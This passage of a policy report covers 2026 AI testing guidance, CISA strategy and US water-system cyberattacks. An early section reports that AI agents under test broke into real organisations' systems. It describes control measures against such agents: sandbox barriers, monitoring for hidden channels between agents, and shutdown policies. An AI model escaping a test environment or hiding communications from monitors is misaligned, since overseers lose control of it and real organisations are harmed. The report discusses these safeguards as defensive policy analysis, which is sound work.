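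The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary threshold also misses any model whose developer chooses not to participate. Some of the strongest freely downloadable models come from China, and their developers have little reason to participate. Joe O'Brien also wants the government to test models that companies use only internally, because the most capable models are often used internally first and some are never released.

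### Testing guidance and the companies' accord

Unlike the June framework, the guidance of 16 October covers the conditions under which developers test their models. It followed a summer in which AI agents under test entered real organisations' systems. According to Johnson, the agencies advise developers to build technical barriers around the test environment, use outside tools to monitor what the model can reach, and look for hidden channels through which agents might leave notes for each other. They also recommend a policy that sets out when to stop a test or take a model offline, and that executives approve a restart only after learning of the risks.

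The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to supervise the model under test. Following that advice would change current practice. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI for this supervision because of the amount of data involved. The agencies want people to help test the controls, and want AI to attack the controls only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

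They also encourage developers to bring in independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established security firms. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins, but they may know less about why a model broke in. An operator that buys an agent could ask for reviews from both kinds of organisation.

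The guidance has no enforcement mechanism, but some of its recommendations overlap with promises companies had already made. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promise, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

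### CISA's strategy, staff and vocabulary

CISA has also set deadlines for reviewing its own work. Its strategy, *CISA 2030*, covers national cyber defence, infrastructure security and resilience, and includes plans to modernise OT and send better-equipped advisers from its ten regional offices. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, CISA will start reviewing its core services within 60 days of the strategy's release, submit a plan with measures of success within 180 days, and report on progress within a year. These deadlines apply to CISA's services and plans, so they do not replace the lapsed yearly assessments of AI risk in each sector.

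The agency must do this with limited resources. In September its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that CISA wanted to hire people with broad knowledge of infrastructure rather than specialists in one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Generalists suit an agency that responds to events because they can move to whichever sector is under attack, but they are less suited to judging how a wrong forecast would affect a dam or a chemical plant. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency have their own sector specialists, so the loss of specialist knowledge at CISA would matter most in the eight sectors that Homeland Security leads alone.

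CISA also appears to have a smaller role in the newest federal work on AI. On 4 October the president announced an interagency task force that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that CISA was not on the task force, although the group plans to consult infrastructure operators.

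The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in reports, websites and policy documents. The order's stated reason is that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do, according to the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term covers the same systems as the legal definition of AI, and agencies need not change older regulations or contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to put into law.

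The order does not change what an operator has to review, but it could cause confusion. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but a federal document may now use "SI" for a small model that predicts pump failures. A reviewer who assumes that guidance on SI is irrelevant to the plant could miss advice about that model. Anyone searching for official guidance now needs to use both "SI" and "AI", since the December 2025 guidance still refers to AI.

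### The United Kingdom's approach

British authorities rely less on fixed dates and publish more of what they learn about AI's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that this testing is voluntary, but they describe the government's role as more institutionalised than under the US framework. Under earlier US agreements, NIST was to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

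The British institute publishes many of its results. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, and any utility could use the new figure to bring its next review forward. US utilities can read the British results, but they get no comparable information from the classified benchmark.

UK regulators judge operators against the Cyber Assessment Framework, so a revision such as the 2025 one, which added AI, can affect operators without a new law. The effect depends largely on how strictly each regulator applies the framework. British authorities also respond to events, much as CISA does. The National Cyber Security Centre reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, six days before CISA's alert. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that the UK and India had issued patching guidance similar to BOD 26-04.

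### Voluntary speed and binding force

The Trump administration's main argument for voluntary measures is that regulation would slow an industry in which it wants the United States to lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that government should work with innovators rather than stifle them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Speed is another reason, and it is easier to check against the record.

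| Revision | Who has to follow it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 testing guidance | Nobody | 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in |
| BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Issued 8 days after the June order; full deadlines 180 days later |
| Revised North American grid standards | Power companies | Take effect about two years after FERC approved them in March 2026 |
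| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Makers and operators of those systems | Start moved back 16 months, to December 2027 |
| Corrected template for sector AI assessments | No current yearly duty | Expected 27 months after GAO's audit |

The voluntary guidance and CISA's binding directive were both quick. How long a change takes depends partly on who has to comply. CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies, and it had discussed the new deadlines with some of them beforehand. FERC regulates companies that may have to change equipment across a power grid, so it gives them longer. The slowest item in the table is not currently binding on anyone, which suggests that weak authority can also cause delay.

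A mistake in voluntary guidance also does less harm than one in a binding rule. If CISA had required every water utility to patch within three days, some might have installed an untested patch and stopped a pump. An article by lawyers in Mondaq cautions that people may read the federal deadlines as a schedule for every organisation. Agencies can publish voluntary advice before they are sure of it and correct it later, and operators can adapt it to their own plants.

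The argument for binding rules is that organisations often do not follow advice. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is publicly available, but organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws in 2025. That figure does not show that a legal duty would have worked better, since some organisations lack staff more than motivation. But an operator that ignores advice faces no consequence from the agency, while its customers bear much of the harm. Deadlines also prompt action, though they do not ensure quality. Every lead agency delivered its assessment under Executive Order 14110 on time, but the content was poor.

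A voluntary scheme can also pressure companies without giving them the protections of a formal rule. Levi and colleagues expect that developers who stay out of the framework may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. In earlier conflicts, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The industry responded by calling for more consistent regulation, according to Gold. Published rules would let a company challenge a decision, which is difficult under a secret framework.

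BOD 26-04 could be a model for combining the two approaches. The duty to fix the most dangerous flaws is binding, but CISA can change the list of flaws at any time and the deadlines every year. Congress could give infrastructure operators a similar duty, with longer deadlines for plant equipment and the option to disconnect it instead of patching it. Small utilities would still need money and staff to comply, and the June order provided no new funding.

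## The 2026 attacks on US water systems as a test of periodic reviews

In late July 2026, attackers locked staff out of controllers at water utilities in several US states. Federal law required larger utilities to review their risks every five years, and the last deadline for those reviews had passed less than four weeks earlier. The attacks show how well a fixed review schedule protects utilities and which ones it doesn't cover.

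### What happened in July

On 27 July, a plant operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the water tower needed filling but the well was not running. The mayor told MPR News that attackers had entered the control system and switched the well off (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). The city asked residents to save water, and staff restored the supply within 90 minutes. More than 30 Minnesota systems were hit at about the same time. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

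According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, the attackers found PLCs exposed to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Staff could then no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases could not control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

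Official counts of the attacks grew for a month. The FBI first knew of incidents in at least seven states. Unnamed sources later put the number at 12 or more, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems possibly linked to Iran-backed hackers* (2026). In late August, CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July, most often controllers wired directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

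Minnesota officials called a system "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not service stopped, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water systems* (2026), so these figures do not show how many towns lost water. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, listed 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. It rated only one of them, a Georgia attack that shut down a pump station, above "medium-low", according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

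A reviewer could also misjudge a utility's risk from the 2026 attacks. The United States has about 170,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, so 100 targets in a month is roughly one in 1,700. But the attackers could reach only controllers exposed to the internet, and nobody has published how many of those exist. The rate was much higher for utilities with exposed controllers, and close to zero for utilities like the one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which keeps its control system off the internet.

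### Who attacked, and whether AI helped

The US government has not formally blamed anyone. Intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Its sources said that officials were still debating which group within the Guard had carried out the attacks. One said officials might be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said he did not think Iran was responsible. CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attack in Aliquippa, has claimed responsibility, but Nikita Shah of CSIS notes in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that Iranian groups publicise and sometimes exaggerate their attacks. In mid-November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets,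 Water Systems* still described the links to Iran as suspected.

Shah considers the campaign opportunistic because the attackers used basic techniques against whatever was poorly defended. If so, a small town cannot justify a low risk rating by arguing that no foreign state would care about it.

No agency has publicly said that AI played a part, and the FBI's notice does not mention it. Attackers do not need AI to change the password on an unprotected controller. The August advisory about AI-written scripts concerned Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI had seen the July method only on Rockwell Automation models. AI might have helped the attackers search for targets, but no published evidence supports that.

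### Who had to carry out a review

In 2002 Congress first required larger water systems to assess their risks, and the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 set the current requirements. Every five years, a community water system serving more than 3,300 people must review its assessment of natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including the security of its "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". It must also have an emergency response plan and certify to EPA that it has met both requirements.

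The table shows the deadlines EPA lists for the current cycle next to some of the places attacked in July, grouped by approximate population.

| People served | Risk assessment due | Response plan due | Attacked in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 31 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Clayton County |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Plymouth |
| 3,301 to 49,999 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | South St. Paul |
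| 3,300 or fewer | None | None | Braham, Maple Plain |

*July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of the country's 49,500 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. The threshold excludes these 40,000 or so systems, which supply only 7 per cent of customers, about 23 million people. Wastewater systems have no equivalent duty. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), GAO testimony given two months before the attacks, reported that EPA had identified both gaps and found that it had limited legal authority to close them.

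Braham had no duty to review its risks because of the threshold. Plymouth and Clayton County did, and their assessments were due months before the attacks. Utilities keep their assessments to themselves, so outsiders cannot tell whether either one had identified the exposed equipment.

### Why a completed review may not have helped

Certification proves little about quality. About 98 per cent of the systems covered certified in the first cycle, according to EPA's *What's Going On?*. Yet in 2024 EPA announced that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the same law. The inspected systems may not have been typical, so the overall rate could be lower. Separately that year, EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each served at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which together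 supplied 26.6 million people.

The law also does not set minimum safeguards. A utility can record that a controller is exposed, describe in its response plan how staff would cope without it, and still leave it connected.

Some utilities may not have known about the connection. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that operators, vendors or contractors had installed cellular modems that might be missing from records and that routine scans might not detect. It told even utilities with mature security programmes to check. A review based on an old equipment list would miss the same modems every five years, so someone has to inspect the pumping stations in person.

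Utilities that each review their own system could also miss what the systems have in common. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer, in *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*, that the attackers used two internet ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) shared by various Minnesota systems. "So anyone who was on those ports got hit," he said. The FBI also saw similar network setups, provided by outside companies, at several victims. One supplier's habits may therefore explain part of the concentration of attacks in Minnesota better than anything about the individual towns.

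The review schedule was also slow compared with the warnings. On 7 April EPA, the FBI, CISA and the NSA warned that hackers linked to Iran were disrupting industrial controllers. They updated the warning on 22 July, four days before the first Minnesota attacks. A large utility that had finished its assessment in March 2025 did not have to review it until 2030. If it had reopened the assessment after the April warning, it would have had almost 16 weeks before the attacks to find and disconnect its controllers. Shah writes that Iranian hackers were using access gained as early as January 2025, before the first deadline of the current cycle.

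Preparations for manual operation limited the damage. Shah credits Minnesota and other states with switching quickly to manual control and backup water, and the FBI found that the damage to a utility depended partly on its ability to do so. Maintaining that ability belongs in the emergency response plan, which utilities in South St. Paul's group did not have to certify until December.

### The requirement that EPA withdrew

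In March 2023 EPA told states to check the cyber security of OT during sanitary surveys, the on-site inspections that states make every three years. Since states inspect small systems too, the requirement would have covered towns like Braham. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, joined by industry groups including the American Water Works Association (AWWA). They argued that EPA had exceeded its authority and skipped public comment, and the states objected to the cost for small towns. A federal appeals court halted the requirement, and EPA withdrew it in October 2023.

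If it had survived, inspectors could have completed a first round by March 2026, four months before the attacks. A utility in Arkansas was among the victims. Gus Serino, a consultant on control systems, told the Washington Post that the fixes were not very costly and would have removed "most of the low-hanging fruit". That is plausible, since an inspector might have found the modem by asking how staff connected to a pump from home. But an inspection helps only if the town acts on the findings, and state inspectors may know more about water treatment than about networks.

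Indiana, Maryland and New York have recently passed their own laws requiring cyber risk assessments for water systems, and as of 10 August officials knew of no attacks there from this campaign. This is weak evidence that the laws worked. If the attackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, the chance of missing those three would have been

(38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.43,

or 43 per cent. The attacks also clustered where utilities had similar equipment, which makes a comparison between states less informative still.

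### Basic safeguards first

Almost every known detail of the campaign supports the case for putting basic safeguards first. The attackers used exposed controllers and default passwords, and the agencies advised disconnecting the controllers, setting strong passwords and practising manual operation. None of these steps requires new technology, and a utility can take a controller off the internet without the testing that a patch needs.

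The weakness of this position is that the agencies had already given the advice. Chris Harris, who runs the Arkansas Rural Water Association, said the group had tried for years to teach operators good practice. After the attacks it urged members to disconnect exposed devices, but Harris did not know how many had. Harris said people in a town of 300 wonder why Iran would bother with them.

Disconnecting also makes more work for a small staff. Braham has two public works employees, and since the attack somebody has had to be inside the plant to change any setting, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). A secure gateway would restore remote access, but the city would have to buy and maintain it, and the mayor said new security technology would strain the budget.

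### What a review of AI would have added

An AI-specific review would probably not have stopped these attacks. No published account describes attackers getting in through a victim's AI system, and a town that did not know about its modem would have gained more from an equipment list than from an analysis of prompt injection.

Later events provide a stronger case for such reviews. In August a ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility for leaking nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that attackers could give the stolen system designs and customer configurations to an AI model and have it write attack tools for Micro-Comm's products. Nobody has reported such an attack, but Micro-Comm's customers have reason to reconsider how much skill an attacker would need. They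 can change that one rating without a separate AI review.

Utilities that use AI in their plants would also have faced a problem that their reviews may not cover. When an attacker changes a controller's network address, its readings stop reaching the historian and any model that depends on it. A pump-failure model might then issue no warnings, and planners could wrongly conclude that the pumps are healthy. According to Mondaq (2026), the July update to the agencies' warning describes more serious attacks, in which intruders falsified display data and disabled shutdown and alarm functions without operators noticing. A model given the same false data would also produce misleading results.

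The 2018 law already covers "automated systems", so a utility can use its existing assessment to ask which software uses each controller's readings and what staff would do if those readings stopped or were false. Those two questions would be enough for most of the 40,000 small systems. A larger utility with agents that can act on equipment needs the fuller tests.

### Binding standards with money

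AWWA, which helped defeat the 2023 requirement, now supports binding rules. On 4 August, AWWA (2026) called for nationwide minimum requirements, shaped by water professionals and adjusted to a utility's size and risk. It supports a House bill under which an independent organisation would write the requirements under EPA oversight, much as NERC writes electricity standards under FERC oversight. The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 10 August, would instead give EPA explicit authority. It would cover both drinking water and wastewater, and require assessments and the correction of significant weaknesses.

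Either bill would address the main defect of the present law, which is that a utility can find a problem and not fix it. The Congressional Research Service warns, however, that many utilities already struggle to meet the existing requirements, that EPA and the states may lack cybersecurity expertise, and that a central collection of utilities' assessments would be a valuable target for attackers. It also points out that power grids connect across states, whereas a failure at one waterworks usually affects only its own community.

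The July campaign weakens that last distinction. Attackers disrupted dozens of water systems within two days. The systems may not share pipes, but they had similar equipment set up in similar ways. Common rules for suppliers and remote connections would address this shared weakness better than rules for each utility alone.

If Congress copied the electricity sector's rules, it could also copy their exemption for low-impact systems, which would probably leave out Braham. If it included every small town, some of the utilities covered would have no employee able to carry out the rules. Pipeline regulation is a more encouraging precedent. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration issued requirements that companies considered too prescriptive. It then revised them with the industry's help, and the Trump administration has kept them.

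### Direct help for small utilities

MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who each do several jobs and rely heavily on contractors. For them, a new rule or a longer advisory mostly adds work. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky therefore argue in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both.

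Existing help is far smaller than the need. In 2025 EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with the utilities to fix them, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. At that rate, helping each of the 40,000 small community systems once would take about 145 years. EPA could start with those that have exposed controllers, although scans may miss the undocumented modems. The agency's $9 million in grants that year went to midsize and large systems, excluding towns like Braham.

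Volunteers fill some of the gap through Project Franklin, which was set up by the hacking conference DEF CON and the National Rural Water Association to send experts to rural utilities. Its co-founder Jake Braun told NPR that philanthropy could not pay for it forever (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The project's partners are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that would defend water systems' operational technology in real time.

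Federal support has meanwhile been shrinking. Hinchman told Congress that Homeland Security's fiscal year 2027 budget request for infrastructure assessments and related work was about 42 per cent below the 2026 level. The request for CISA's work with outside partners, which includes technical assistance to operators, was about 65 per cent lower than in 2026.

Both free assistance and a mandate are needed. Free assistance reaches only the towns that ask for it, and Harris's experience suggests that many do not ask until they have been attacked. A mandate would reach the rest, but a town with two employees could comply only if somebody else did the work or paid for it.

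### What governments had adopted by December 2026

By early December 2026 no new federal cyber security mandate for water systems was in force. The table gives the last reported status of the main measures.

| Measure | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | Let EPA require assessments and repairs | Introduced in the Senate in August |
| Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act | Create an independent body to write minimum requirements | Before Congress, with AWWA's support |
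| Water Resources Development Act of 2026 | Authorise grants for cyber security, including at wastewater systems | Before Congress in late August |
| CISA's incident-reporting rule | Require covered operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours | Under White House review since 1 October |
| Project Watershed 250 in Texas | Give participating utilities free assessments, repairs and defensive tools | Launched on 31 August |

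The reporting rule had missed its September target, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule could shorten the delay between the first attacks and a national count, which was a month in this case, but it would not require anyone to disconnect a controller. Passing the grant bill would not guarantee money. Congress had authorised two earlier programmes to help water systems with cyber security but had never specified funding for them, according to the Congressional Research Service.
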